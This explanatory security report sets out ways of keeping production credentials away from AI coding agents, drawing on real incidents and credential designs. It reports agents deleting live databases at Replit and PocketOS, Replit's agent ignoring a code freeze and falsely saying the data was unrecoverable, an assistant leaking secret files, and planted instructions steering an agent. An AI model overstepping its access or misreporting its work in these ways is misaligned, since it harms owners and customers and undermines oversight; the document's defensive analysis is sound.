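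The intruders began in a test tenant, a separate directory of users and applications that Microsoft kept for non-production work. They guessed the password of an old account there by trying a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being blocked. They also sent their traffic through home internet connections, which made it look ordinary. The account had no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), so the password was enough to sign in.

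From the test tenant, the intruders took control of an old test application that had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. They then used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allowed access to company mailboxes. According to Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, the intruders were targeting email from November 2023 to January 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that they read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft later disclosed that they had also accessed source code and internal systems.

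Microsoft says its current policies would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up that tenant today. This would have made the test tenant harder to break into, but the application would still have had its rights, so anyone who found another way in could have followed the same route. The Stack points out that Microsoft never named the application and left many gaps in its account of the incident, so outsiders can't tell what the application was for or why it kept those rights.

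Microsoft advises other companies to review the privileges of every user and application, starting with those that nobody recognises or uses any more. For a test application, the review has to cover the rights it holds in other environments, because it may look harmless in its own tenant.

### Removing trust relations, shared administrators and network routes

The search for such connections should start in production, because its settings show which outside accounts, applications and identity systems it accepts. The bookshop's administrator would list them all and check which ones somebody in development can control. For each of those, the administrator would remove production's trust in it or, if it is an application, move it into production, where fewer people can change it.

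People can also connect development to production. An engineer who administers both gives production rights to every program that runs under the same sign-in, much as Alice's desktop did in *Heat-ray*. Amazon's outage in December 2025 involved a coding agent with such rights. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, blamed Kiro, Amazon's own agent. According to the account relayed by The Decoder, Kiro decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage.

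Amazon calls this inaccurate and attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The argument continued into March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

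The dispute over blame doesn't much affect the design. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. If that is right, a team shouldn't run any development tool under a role that can change live services. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, though The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer. The bookshop could also give each engineer two accounts and run the agent only under the everyday one, which would have no production rights.

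Network rules can stop a thief who already has a production password. If the live database accepts connections only from the live shop's servers, someone who copies the password to a laptop can't use it to connect from there. Common exceptions are a private link between the development and production networks, a remote-access service for staff, and the build pipeline, which has to reach production to deploy. When a laptop is connected to the staff service, an agent running on it can use the same routes as the laptop's owner.

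### Production secrets in development files

This separation fails if somebody puts a production password in a development file. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* (2026) describes a case that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file containing an access token for GitLab, where the code was hosted. The file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

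The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. Later, a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, so the assistant printed all of the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused them, and NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories. But the assistant didn't have to bypass any barrier, because the instructions led it to the file.

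Splitting the file would have kept the production passwords out of those 10 sessions. It wouldn't have helped with the environment variables, so the team also has to start the agent with a short list of permitted variables instead of every variable on the machine.

Production secrets also get into development files through typed commands. In Claude Code, a developer can approve a command by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", and the program saves that exact command, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of the resulting files, including the password to a production database, according to Cybernews. The program tries to keep the file out of shared code, but GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this protection is stored on one laptop and is not copied with the project. GitLab recommends excluding the file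 in the project's own settings and rejecting any upload that adds it. Teams have to delete existing copies first, because the upload rule checks only newly added files.

Apiiro warns that search tools mostly miss passwords typed this way, so withholding production passwords from anyone working in development is more reliable. The platform can supply those passwords directly to the live program when it starts.

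### Replit's shared database

Replit, whose agent builds and runs applications for its users, adopted this separation after the agent deleted live data in July 2025. The data belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business SaaStr. Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database* reports that the agent ignored an instruction to freeze the code and deleted records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It then falsely claimed that nobody could restore them. Lemkin recovered them the next day with Replit's rollback function. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the deletion happened without rollback, which is closer to the agent's claim than to what Lemkin found.

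Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that an application's development and live versions used to share one database, so a change made during development could damage the live application. Anyone who had the database's connection string (its address and password in one line) could read and change the data. When a user copied an application, the copy received the same connection string, so both applications wrote to the same database.

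Replit now gives each published application separate databases for development and production. The setting that holds the connection string has the same name in both environments but a different value in each. The agent's sessions receive only the development value, so the agent can't change production data. The live program receives the production value when its owner publishes it. The new development databases also accept connections only from inside the application, so a leaked connection string is useless elsewhere. Replit shut down the last shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

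Publishing the application is the one remaining route from development into production, kept because the owner needs it. If the agent deletes a column in the development database, publishing deletes it in production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner try them on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. The owner can still lose the column by approving the change without reading it.

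Some users wanted the old arrangement back. In a discussion on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for having two databases but finds them annoying during busy development. Another suggests copying the development database's address and password into production's settings, and a third replies that this works. After that change, new customers' records would go into the development database, where the agent can read and delete them. Replit describes a way to check for this problem by comparing the connection strings in the two environments. If they name the same endpoint, the environments may share a database.

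### Invented, masked and copied data

Separate test and live databases don't help much if both contain the same customers' data. Suppose the bookshop copies its live database into the test database to give programmers realistic orders to work with. More people and programs use the test key than the cloud key, so this example assumes an invented 0.4 chance that the test key leaks in a year, twice the cloud key's. With the same 0.9 chance of success and the same $10 million loss, the expected yearly loss is 0.4 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $3.6 million. Copying the data makes the test key the most dangerous credential in the inventory, even though its permissions haven't changed.

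If the test data contains only invented customer records, its theft doesn't harm any real customers. But invented records include only the oddities somebody thought of. Real customers have apostrophes in their surnames, five-line addresses, and orders from 2009 in a format the shop has since abandoned. The team can gradually improve the test data by adding an invented record for each oddity it discovers.

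Masked data starts from real records and replaces the parts that identify people. A masking program might turn each name into a made-up one, using the same replacement everywhere so that a customer's orders still belong together. This preserves the strange formats and proportions of real data, but the remaining details may still identify people. Suppose a bookshop has 50,000 customers spread evenly over 2,000 postcodes and 60 birth years. There are 120,000 combinations, so a customer shares theirs with about 0.42 others on average, and the chance of sharing it with nobody is about e^(−0.42), or 66%. Anyone who knows such a customer's postcode and birth year could pick out that person's orders. Real customers cluster in towns and age groups, so the true share of customers with a unique combination would be lower, but the masking program should still replace the postcode and birth year or make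 them less precise.

Free text is harder to mask. A delivery note that asks the driver to leave the parcel with a named neighbour identifies two people, and a program that replaces only the name column will leave the note unchanged. The masking should also run inside production and send out only the result, because if the team copies real records into development and masks them there, the raw copy may survive in a backup.

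Copying production data into development is therefore the riskiest choice, and a team that needs the copy should protect it as carefully as production. Copying development data into a live application can also cause trouble. Replit warns that this data may include test accounts, so owners should copy it only if it is safe in the live application. A test account with an easily guessed password would let strangers into the application.

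### Faults that appear only with production data

Programmers reasonably object that some faults never appear with invented records, so somebody has to look at the real ones. Suppose the bookshop's checkout fails for 12 customers even though every test passes. The team has less dangerous ways to let the agent investigate than giving it the cloud key until it finds the fault.

| Kind of access | Could the agent delete records? | Could the agent copy records elsewhere? | Would a leaked credential work next week? |
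|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No | Yes | Yes, for reading |
| Time-limited | Yes, during the session | Yes, during the session | No |
| Supervised, with an engineer holding the credential | Only if the engineer runs the command | Only what the engineer passes on | Nothing leaks from the agent's workspace |

Replit gives its agent read-only access to production through a read replica, a continually updated copy that accepts no changes. This would have prevented the loss of Lemkin's records, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading private data. Replit suggests checking which database an application uses by prompting the agent to show the five newest rows of the main production table. For the bookshop, those rows could contain five customers' names and addresses, which would then be in the text the model reads.

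A time limit mainly protects against old copies of a credential. If the bookshop opens access for one hour a month, its key works for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours. If a thief tries the key at a random moment, the chance of a useful leak falls from 0.2 to about 0.0003. The real risk is higher because keys often leak while somebody is using them, and an agent can misuse a key only during the session, when access is open. An hour would be enough for an intruder like the one in Microsoft's ARTEX report, who needed five minutes to start taking data.

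Supervision depends on the supervisor's attention. Cybernews notes that developers who get too many permission requests may stop reading them carefully, which is how some of the secrets in Apiiro's count got into the files. Supervision works better when the engineer holds the credential and runs the commands than when the agent holds it and asks before each step. An inattentive engineer may still run a bad command, but the agent can't use the credential by itself.

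These kinds of access work well together. For the 12 failed checkouts, an engineer could open a read-only session that expires after an hour, find the failed orders and give the agent only the error message and the format of the faulty field. If all 12 surnames contain an apostrophe, the engineer adds an invented customer with a similar surname to the test database, and the agent can fix the fault there.

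Some faults depend on the number of records, such as a search that becomes slow at ten million orders. Ten million computer-generated orders may be enough to test for those. The team may need a full copy of the real data to test a change to the database's structure that fails only on real records. Replit's temporary preview, for example, is an isolated copy of production for trying out such changes. The bookshop should keep its copy under production's access rules and delete it when the test ends.

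The approved route also has to be quick enough that people use it. In another case that NordLayer found, a company's official connection blocked an AI assistant from reading the company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether a newly created access token would get around the block, and it did. The employee may only have wanted to save time. If an engineer at the bookshop has to wait two days for a read-only session while customers can't pay, somebody will probably paste the cloud key into the agent's settings file.

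## Restricting what a credential can do, for how long and from where

The bookshop's live programs still need credentials that work in production. One program must read real addresses to send out parcels, and another must put new code on the live servers. A team can limit what such a credential does, which resources it works on, how much its holder can spend, how long it lasts and where it works. It can also require a second person to approve the most destructive requests. Each limit stops some kinds of misuse but not others, as two organisations found in 2026.

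### PocketOS's nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the service, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found the token it needed for the deletion in a file unrelated to its task.

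Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He didn't know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. A single request deleted the volume that held the live data. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's later explanation may not describe what led to its action, but the rules hadn't prevented the deletion.

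Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume, so those seemed to be lost too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of those customers. Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway later recovered the data.

The two companies disagree about whether Crane could have used a safer token. He says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest route through the settings produced the broadest one. Railway's documentation, *Public API*, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment of one project. It mentions no way to limit any of them to particular actions.

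Both are therefore partly right. Crane needed a token that could only change web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live service, as seems likely, the narrowest token available to him was one for the production environment, and the documentation mentions no restriction that would stop such a token from deleting a volume.

### Allowed actions and named resources

Cloud providers such as Amazon let an administrator list a credential's permitted actions and the resources they apply to. Britain's Government Digital Service, for example, had a program that copied its code from GitHub to a backup in Amazon's cloud. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) shows that the program's permissions allowed it to pull code from and push code to every backup repository in the account. After Datadog's researchers found that strangers could use these permissions, the service removed the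 one for pulling, since a backup program only has to push. This stops a thief from reading private code through the program's access, though not from overwriting the backups. Naming the repositories one by one would have helped less, because the program had to back up all of them.

For an agent that works on one project at a time, restricting the credential to a named resource helps more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. With GitHub's older type of token and its usual repository permission, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. GitHub's newer tokens can limit the agent to reading one repository. According to Parkinson and colleagues, that restriction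 would have prevented a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private ones.

Limiting a credential to certain resources is less effective when the team doesn't know exactly what those resources contain. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a query tool that it accidentally exposed to the public. The tool was meant to return only public data, but a bug could have given outsiders access to a database of unpublished results. The database also held some output from private models, although METR had intended it to cover only publicly available ones. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that anyone had stolen the data.

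### Spending and request limits

Limits on actions and resources don't help when a thief wants to use a key for its intended purpose. This happened to METR in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server and controlled them through a web page that was supposed to require a Google sign-in. AI had written much of the page's code, and a flaw in that code silently turned the sign-in off. METR suspects the attacker found the page by searching newly registered websites for names related to AI agents.

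The attacker asked an agent for its model key, then added a login key to the server so they could return. Over three weeks, the attacker used the model key to consume credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone. METR's staff were also used to heavy traffic and spurious error messages, and their usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the developer was rejecting for exceeding its rate limit.

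The stolen key opened only models that the public could already use, because METR keeps its keys for private models separate. But the developer offered no way to set a spending limit on such a key, and the thief used an average of about $29,000 worth of credits a day. A hypothetical limit of $2,000 a day would have kept the total to about $42,000 even if nobody had noticed for three weeks. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, but an alert is weaker than a limit because the key keeps working until somebody responds.

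A spending limit is easiest to set when normal use is small and steady. KPMG describes a three-person team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month, until charges on its stolen Google key reached more than $82,000 in 48 hours. A limit of $500 a month would have prevented nearly all of those charges without interrupting the team's normal work. METR's usage during evaluations is large and irregular, so a limit low enough to hinder a thief might also stop an evaluation halfway.

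Limits on the number of requests slow down a program that tries thousands of passwords or copies a database one record at a time. Railway, for example, allows its professional customers 10,000 API requests an hour and 50 a second. Such a limit could not have prevented PocketOS's deletion, which took one request.

### Exchanging a workload identity for a short-lived credential

Many programs don't need to store a key at all. A workload identity is an identity that the platform gives to a running program, which the program can exchange for a credential that soon expires. Datadog Security Labs describes how this works when a job running on GitHub needs access to Amazon's cloud:

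1. An administrator configures the Amazon account to trust identity tokens from GitHub. The administrator also creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily, and writes conditions for using it.
2. When the job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs a short message containing claims, which are statements about the job. The subject claim gives the repository and usually the branch (a separate line of work on the code), and the audience claim names the service that should accept the token.
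3. The job sends the token to Amazon and names the role it wants.
4. Amazon checks GitHub's signature with GitHub's public key and compares the claims with the role's conditions.
5. If everything matches, Amazon issues a temporary credential with the role's permissions.

GitHub's identity token expires in less than five minutes. The temporary Amazon credential lasts longer, an hour in Datadog's example. A thief who copies the repository's files won't find an Amazon key in them, but an intruder who can run code inside the job can request a new credential just as the job does.

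Much depends on the comparison in step 4. For a message m with signature s, Amazon should grant the role only if

Verify(GitHub's public key, m, s) = true, and audience = Amazon, and subject = the bookshop's repository and branch.

GitHub signs tokens for all its users with the same set of keys, so a token from a stranger's job passes the signature check. The stranger's job can also request a token with Amazon as the audience, so only the subject distinguishes the bookshop's job from everyone else's.

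### How the wrong program gets in

Datadog's researchers tested how often administrators forget to check the subject. They searched public GitHub files for the names of Amazon roles and found more than 500, from over 275 accounts. They then tried to take on each role with a token from their own unrelated repository. Some attempts succeeded, though Datadog doesn't say how many.

One of the open roles was the backup role at Britain's Government Digital Service. Its configuration looked correct because it included conditions on both the subject and the audience, but the two had the same label. The software that processed the file kept only the second, so any GitHub job could take the role. Datadog used the role to read private code. The service fixed it within 26 hours and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

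According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, Amazon now rejects a new or edited role that trusts GitHub without a condition on the subject. Datadog notes that older roles can still lack this condition.

A condition can also be too loose. Many administrators put an asterisk in the subject, which matches anything. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* calls it extremely common to accept every branch of a repository this way. If the bookshop did this, an agent allowed to write only to a test branch could add a job there and take on the role meant for releases. Some roles accept every repository in an organisation, and BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns that anyone who can write to one of those repositories can then use the role. It recommends restricting powerful roles to protected branches, where not everyone can add code.

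Even an exact match can let in the wrong program, because GitHub names can be reused. If a company deletes its GitHub account, a stranger can register the same name, create a repository with the old title and receive tokens with the old subject. In *Sub:jugation*, Skverer (2026) checked the GitHub names trusted by cloud roles at customers of the security company Astrix. Nobody owned 14% of the names in Amazon roles and 24% of those in Microsoft's equivalent. An attacker also needs the role's name, but more than 13% of the public job files that Skverer examined contained it in plain text.

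GitHub solves this by adding permanent numbers to the subject, so that the new owner of an old name gets a different subject. The change applies to repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners switch. The first version of the fix joined each name to its number with a hyphen. GitHub names can contain hyphens, so a stranger could have registered a name that already ended in somebody else's number. GitHub now uses the @ symbol instead.

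Administrators can also check claims in the token besides its subject. AWS News' *AWS STS now supports validation of select identity provider specific claims* (2026) reports that Amazon's roles can now include conditions on other claims GitHub makes about a job. For the bookshop, the safest rule would name one repository, with its permanent number, and one protected branch.

### Whether an hour is short enough

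A one-hour lifetime, which teams sometimes treat as enough protection by itself, does little against a thief who needs only a few minutes. If a thief gets a token at a random moment during its lifetime L and needs a time t to finish the job, the probability that enough time remains is 1 − t/L when t is shorter than L, and zero otherwise.

| Token lifetime | Nine-second deletion | Five-minute theft | Three-hour intrusion |
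|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99.99% | 99.7% | 87.5% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 91.7% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 98.5% | 50% | 0% |

The five-minute figure comes from Microsoft's ARTEX case. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites a finding by security researchers at Unit 42 that thieves who resell access to AI models also start using stolen keys within minutes. In one case, the unauthorised use cost nearly $1 million before the victim contained it.

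The zeros in the table are too optimistic because they hold only if the thief needs the same token until the end. An intruder can use the first few minutes to obtain longer-lasting access. METR's attacker, for example, added a login key to the server. If METR's model keys had each expired after an hour, the attacker would have needed about 500 of them over three weeks, but could perhaps have used a small program to collect each new one from the same server.

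Short lifetimes are mainly useful for making old copies of a credential useless. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token in PocketOS's case as long-lived. A one-hour token would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it in an unrelated file. The same would be true of most keys that Truffle Security found in public code. A short lifetime is therefore worth having for every credential, but it can't be the only thing protecting the customer records.

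### Tying a credential to a place or a private key

If a credential works only from certain network locations, a copy used anywhere else fails immediately. Network rules can set this limit for a database password, and Amazon's permission rules can set it for a cloud key, by allowing requests only from certain internet addresses or a particular private network. Someone who took over a server inside that network could still use the key. The restriction is weaker for keys on office laptops, because a whole office often shares one internet address.

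Sender-constrained credentials are more precise. Each one works only with a private key that its rightful user holds, and the service checks for that key whenever the credential is used. Two internet standards describe how to do this with access tokens.

Under RFC 8705, the program presents a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. The token contains a fingerprint of the certificate, and the service refuses the token if the fingerprint doesn't match the certificate presented. This check covers everything sent over that connection.

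RFC 9449, known as DPoP, has the program sign every request separately. For each one, it creates a short proof that includes the type of request, the web address, the time, a number it has never used before and a fingerprint of the token. It signs this proof with its private key. The token names the matching public key by its fingerprint, so for a proof p with signature s the service checks that

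fingerprint(K) = the fingerprint in the token, and Verify(K, p, s) = true,

where K is the public key that came with the proof. Somebody who has copied only the token can't produce a valid signature. Copying an old proof doesn't help much either, because it fits only one type of request to one address, and a careful service rejects numbers it has already seen.

This protection fails if the bookshop keeps the private key in a file next to the token. A security chip in the computer is safer because it can sign with a key without releasing it.

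Tying a token to a chip in one machine doesn't block harmful requests sent from that machine. PocketOS's agent was using a token from the developer's own machine, so this wouldn't have prevented the deletion. If planted instructions lead an agent to send a harmful request, the program still signs it in the normal way and the service accepts it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking each action when the agent attempts it, and lists the lack of such checks among the main gaps in current systems.

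### The Agent Authenticator design

Ganesan proposes a system that combines a private key with such a check. The Agent Authenticator is a separate program that keeps a different private key for each service in secure hardware, where the agent can't read it. Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate with a passkey, the kind of credential people unlock with a fingerprint or face. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, when the permission ends, and which actions need a new approval each time.

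When the agent requests an action, the software that launched it reads the service's address from the live connection. The agent can't supply this address, so an attacker who tricks it into contacting an impostor can't get a signature that the real service would accept. The authenticator then compares the request with the mandate and, if the action needs approval, sends a description to the person's phone. It signs only after these steps, and the service replies with a short-lived token that follows the DPoP standard.

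Ganesan considers how the design would have affected five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. One of the three it would have blocked is the 2025 Nx attack, in which malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. With the keys in hardware, there would have been nothing on the disks to collect. One of the other two involved instructions planted in a GitHub issue. A mandate would have limited the agent to named repositories, but the agent could still have misused those.

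These are one person's judgements about a system that nobody has fully built, as Ganesan acknowledges. The contained cases also depend on someone having written a narrow mandate. Most desktop operating systems can't reliably prove which program is asking for a signature, so malicious software on the same machine might get one.

Services would also have to change. Ganesan cites an analysis of MCP servers in which only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard framework for granting limited access, which DPoP extends. Even OAuth servers usually issue bearer tokens unless someone configures them not to.

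### A second approval for destructive actions

When PocketOS lost its database, users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Since 1 May 2026, the API has had the same 48-hour delay, and Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

Delaying deletions protects data even when nobody approved the deletion in advance, as long as the owner notices in time. It does not protect against theft, because nobody can undo the copying of customer records.

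Approval in advance works for both, provided the agent can't give it. Railway's own agent holds destructive changes until a user reviews them. Crane suggests asking the user to type the volume's name or sending a message to their phone. An agent could easily type the name, so the phone message is better. Too many requests can make people careless. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its requests, though many of those were surely harmless. Approvals are therefore best kept for a few actions, such as deleting a volume or exporting the customer table.

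Applied to the two incidents, the restrictions would have had quite different effects:

| Restriction | PocketOS's deletion | METR's stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Prevents it if the token can only change web addresses | No effect, because the thief used the key for its normal purpose |
| Named resources | Prevents it if the token excludes production | Kept private models out of reach |
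| Spending or request limit | No effect on a single request | Limits the loss |
| One-hour lifetime | Probably prevents it | Forces the thief to keep collecting new keys |
| Use from one machine only | No effect, because the agent was on the right machine | Forces the thief to work through the server |
| Second approval | Prevents it if the agent can't approve | Impractical for every request to a model |

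### Predicting what an agent will need

A token that can only change web addresses is easy to specify because that job never varies. The permissions an agent needs differ from task to task, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that they can also change during a task, as the agent discovers what is wrong. A team that grants only the minimum therefore gets a stream of requests for more.

Past use is a reasonable guide to which permissions an ordinary program needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's finding that accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, which suggests that administrators could remove many permissions without anyone noticing. Past use is a poorer guide for an agent, because its next task may be unlike its last.

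Agents also don't reliably choose the least powerful tool available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. So a team can't give an agent broad permissions and count on it to use only the ones it needs.

Parkinson and colleagues propose putting a price on extra permissions. An agent starts with a small basic set and can borrow more for a limited time, within boundaries its owner sets. It pays for them from a budget that gradually refills. Reading might cost 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The agent sees these prices while planning, so it can choose a cheaper way to do the task or return permissions early.

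The price also rises when permissions are dangerous in combination. The proposal tracks whether an agent has read text from strangers, has had access to sensitive data, and has been able to send data out or change things. If φ is the fraction of the three that apply, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). The multiplier is 1.5 when one applies and 3 when two do, and the system refuses any request that would make all three apply. Giving back a permission doesn't reset the count, because the agent may still remember what it read.

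This rule could block ordinary work. To fix a fault that a customer reported, the bookshop's agent has to read a stranger's text, look at private code and save a change. If the team counts private code as sensitive, the agent can't finish the task in one session, so someone would have to rewrite the bug report or loosen the rule.

Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the system and leave open how well it would work. The studies they cite measure excess permissions and approvals, not how often a strict system refuses something an agent legitimately needs. Even a low rate of wrong refusals would matter. If a task takes 40 steps and each step has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

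The bookshop could measure this rate itself. It could start the agent with read access to one repository and permission to write to a test branch, record every refusal, and have the owner review the list each week. Repeated refusals of requests that the agent had good reason to make would justify a permanent permission. For one-off needs, the bookshop could issue a credential that expires the same day.

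Wrong refusals from a narrow credential waste an agent's time and can make it more likely to search for a broader credential. PocketOS's agent searched for a token because its credentials didn't match, and the one it found gave access to everything in the account. A narrow credential therefore protects production only if the agent can't reach a broader one.

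## Keeping valuable credentials out of the agent's workspace

Some tasks need a powerful credential. Suppose the bookshop wants its agent to correct the prices of 40 books in the live shop. The only key that can change prices is the shop's administration key, which can also read orders and issue refunds. If the agent holds a copy, a stranger could obtain it by planting instructions that the agent follows, or by finding it in a carelessly kept log file.

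A credential broker is a service outside the agent's workspace that keeps the real credential and makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent can work without holding the key. The agent gets a placeholder, a piece of text that goes where the key would go but that no outside service accepts. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) explains that because an agent may leak the key it works with, a team must keep that key "hidden from precisely that software component that is supposed to use it".

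### One request through a broker

The agent could correct the price of one book like this:

1. The agent writes an ordinary request to change the price, with the placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The broker receives the request and checks its destination. It refuses anything not addressed to the shop's administration service.
3. The broker checks the action. This agent may change a price, but it may not read orders or issue refunds.
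4. The broker checks the task. The book must be one of the 40, the permission must still be valid, and the agent must have some of its allowance of 50 requests left.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
6. When the reply arrives, the broker removes any copy of the key and passes the rest to the agent.
7. The broker records the request and its decision, without the key, in a log that the agent can't change.

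*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that works much like this. Before making a request, the agent asks for permission for a stated purpose and receives a handle that works only in its own session. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so one program can't pose as another. As in DPoP, every request carries the time and a fresh number, so nobody can reuse a recorded request. The broker also checks the contents of a web request against a fixed template. At the bookshop, such a template could stop an agent from adding a refund to a price change.

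Step 6 matters because some services send back what they receive. OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide to letting models run commands, uses such a service in its example. The agent sends a placeholder to a website that returns the request's headers (the lines at the top that carry details such as the key). If nothing removed the key from that response, the agent would see it. OpenAI says that real keys don't appear in the text its model reads.

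### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI's hosted agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The sandbox contains only the placeholder, and a network proxy outside it inserts the real key. The owner lists the hosts that the sandbox may connect to and, separately, the hosts that may receive each key. The second list accepts only exact host names, so it can't limit a key to particular paths or actions. The proxy therefore performs step 2 but leaves steps 3 and 4 to the key's own permissions. If a GitHub token can delete a repository, the agent can delete it by sending the placeholder.

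The owner can instead limit what the agent can do by connecting it through an MCP server with a list of allowed tools. OpenAI's example only lets the agent search and read bug reports.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar vault, in which the owner registers each key with the domains it can reach. With the "unrestricted" setting, Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to any host that the sandbox's network rules permit. If those rules include a site that a stranger controls, the agent could send the real key there. The owner also chooses whether Anthropic replaces the placeholder in a request's headers or in its body. The body is riskier, because an agent that wrote the placeholder in a public comment on a permitted site might publish the real key.

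A placeholder works only if the key is sent in the request. Programs that use Amazon's cloud, for example, normally sign a request with their key and never send the key. OpenAI's placeholder can't produce a signature, so OpenAI recommends keeping such a key in the owner's application and giving the agent a function that performs the operation. The bookshop could write a function that returns the number of orders on a given date, and the agent could call it without seeing the cloud key or a customer's name.

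### Secrets that are gone before the agent starts

Many tasks need a credential only at the beginning, for example to download a private software package. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, handles this. A setup script with access to the secrets installs what the project needs, and Codex then removes the secrets before starting the agent. For such tasks this is safer than a broker, because the agent can neither read the credential nor ask anything else to use it.

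The setup script can still leave a copy of a secret in the workspace. Some tools save a password in a settings file when they download a package, and removing the original secret doesn't delete that file. Codex also keeps the prepared workspace for up to 12 hours, and for business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares it. One leftover password could therefore be visible to several colleagues' agents. The last step of the script should delete such files.

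Setup-only secrets don't help a program that needs its key while it runs. In the forum discussion *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, one user describes a Python program that calls several language models and needs their keys while Codex tests it. Codex also offers ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task, but the agent can read them, so a broker would suit this program better.

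Other products also run setup before the agent starts, but the owner has to check which credentials remain available afterwards. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a setup script that runs before Claude begins and environment variables that apply to the session. GitHub separates its Copilot cloud agent's secrets from those for the build pipeline, which helps a team keep deployment keys away from the agent. However, the scripts and tools that Copilot runs can read environment variables set this way, so a team should put only keys with limited access there.

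### A proxy for one code branch

An agent that writes code has to push it, or upload its commits to the shared repository. A token with write access can usually change every branch that the repository's rules don't protect. A push proxy is a broker that handles only pushes. It keeps the token and checks which branch each push would change. The bookshop's proxy could accept pushes to a branch called "price-fix" and refuse all others. Someone who took over the agent could then add commits to that branch, but couldn't change the live shop's code unless they could do so through the build pipeline.

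Hiding the token from an agent and limiting which branches the agent can change are separate protections. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki, reports that Anthropic's agents push and fetch code without handling the token. That prevents theft of the token, but the owner must still find out which branches the agent can change.

| Arrangement | What the agent can read | What the agent can still do | Unsuitable for |
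|---|---|---|---|
| Broker with a placeholder | The placeholder | Anything the broker accepts | Requests that the program must sign itself |
| Setup-only secret | Nothing, if setup leaves no copy | Use what the setup script installed | Programs that need the key while running |
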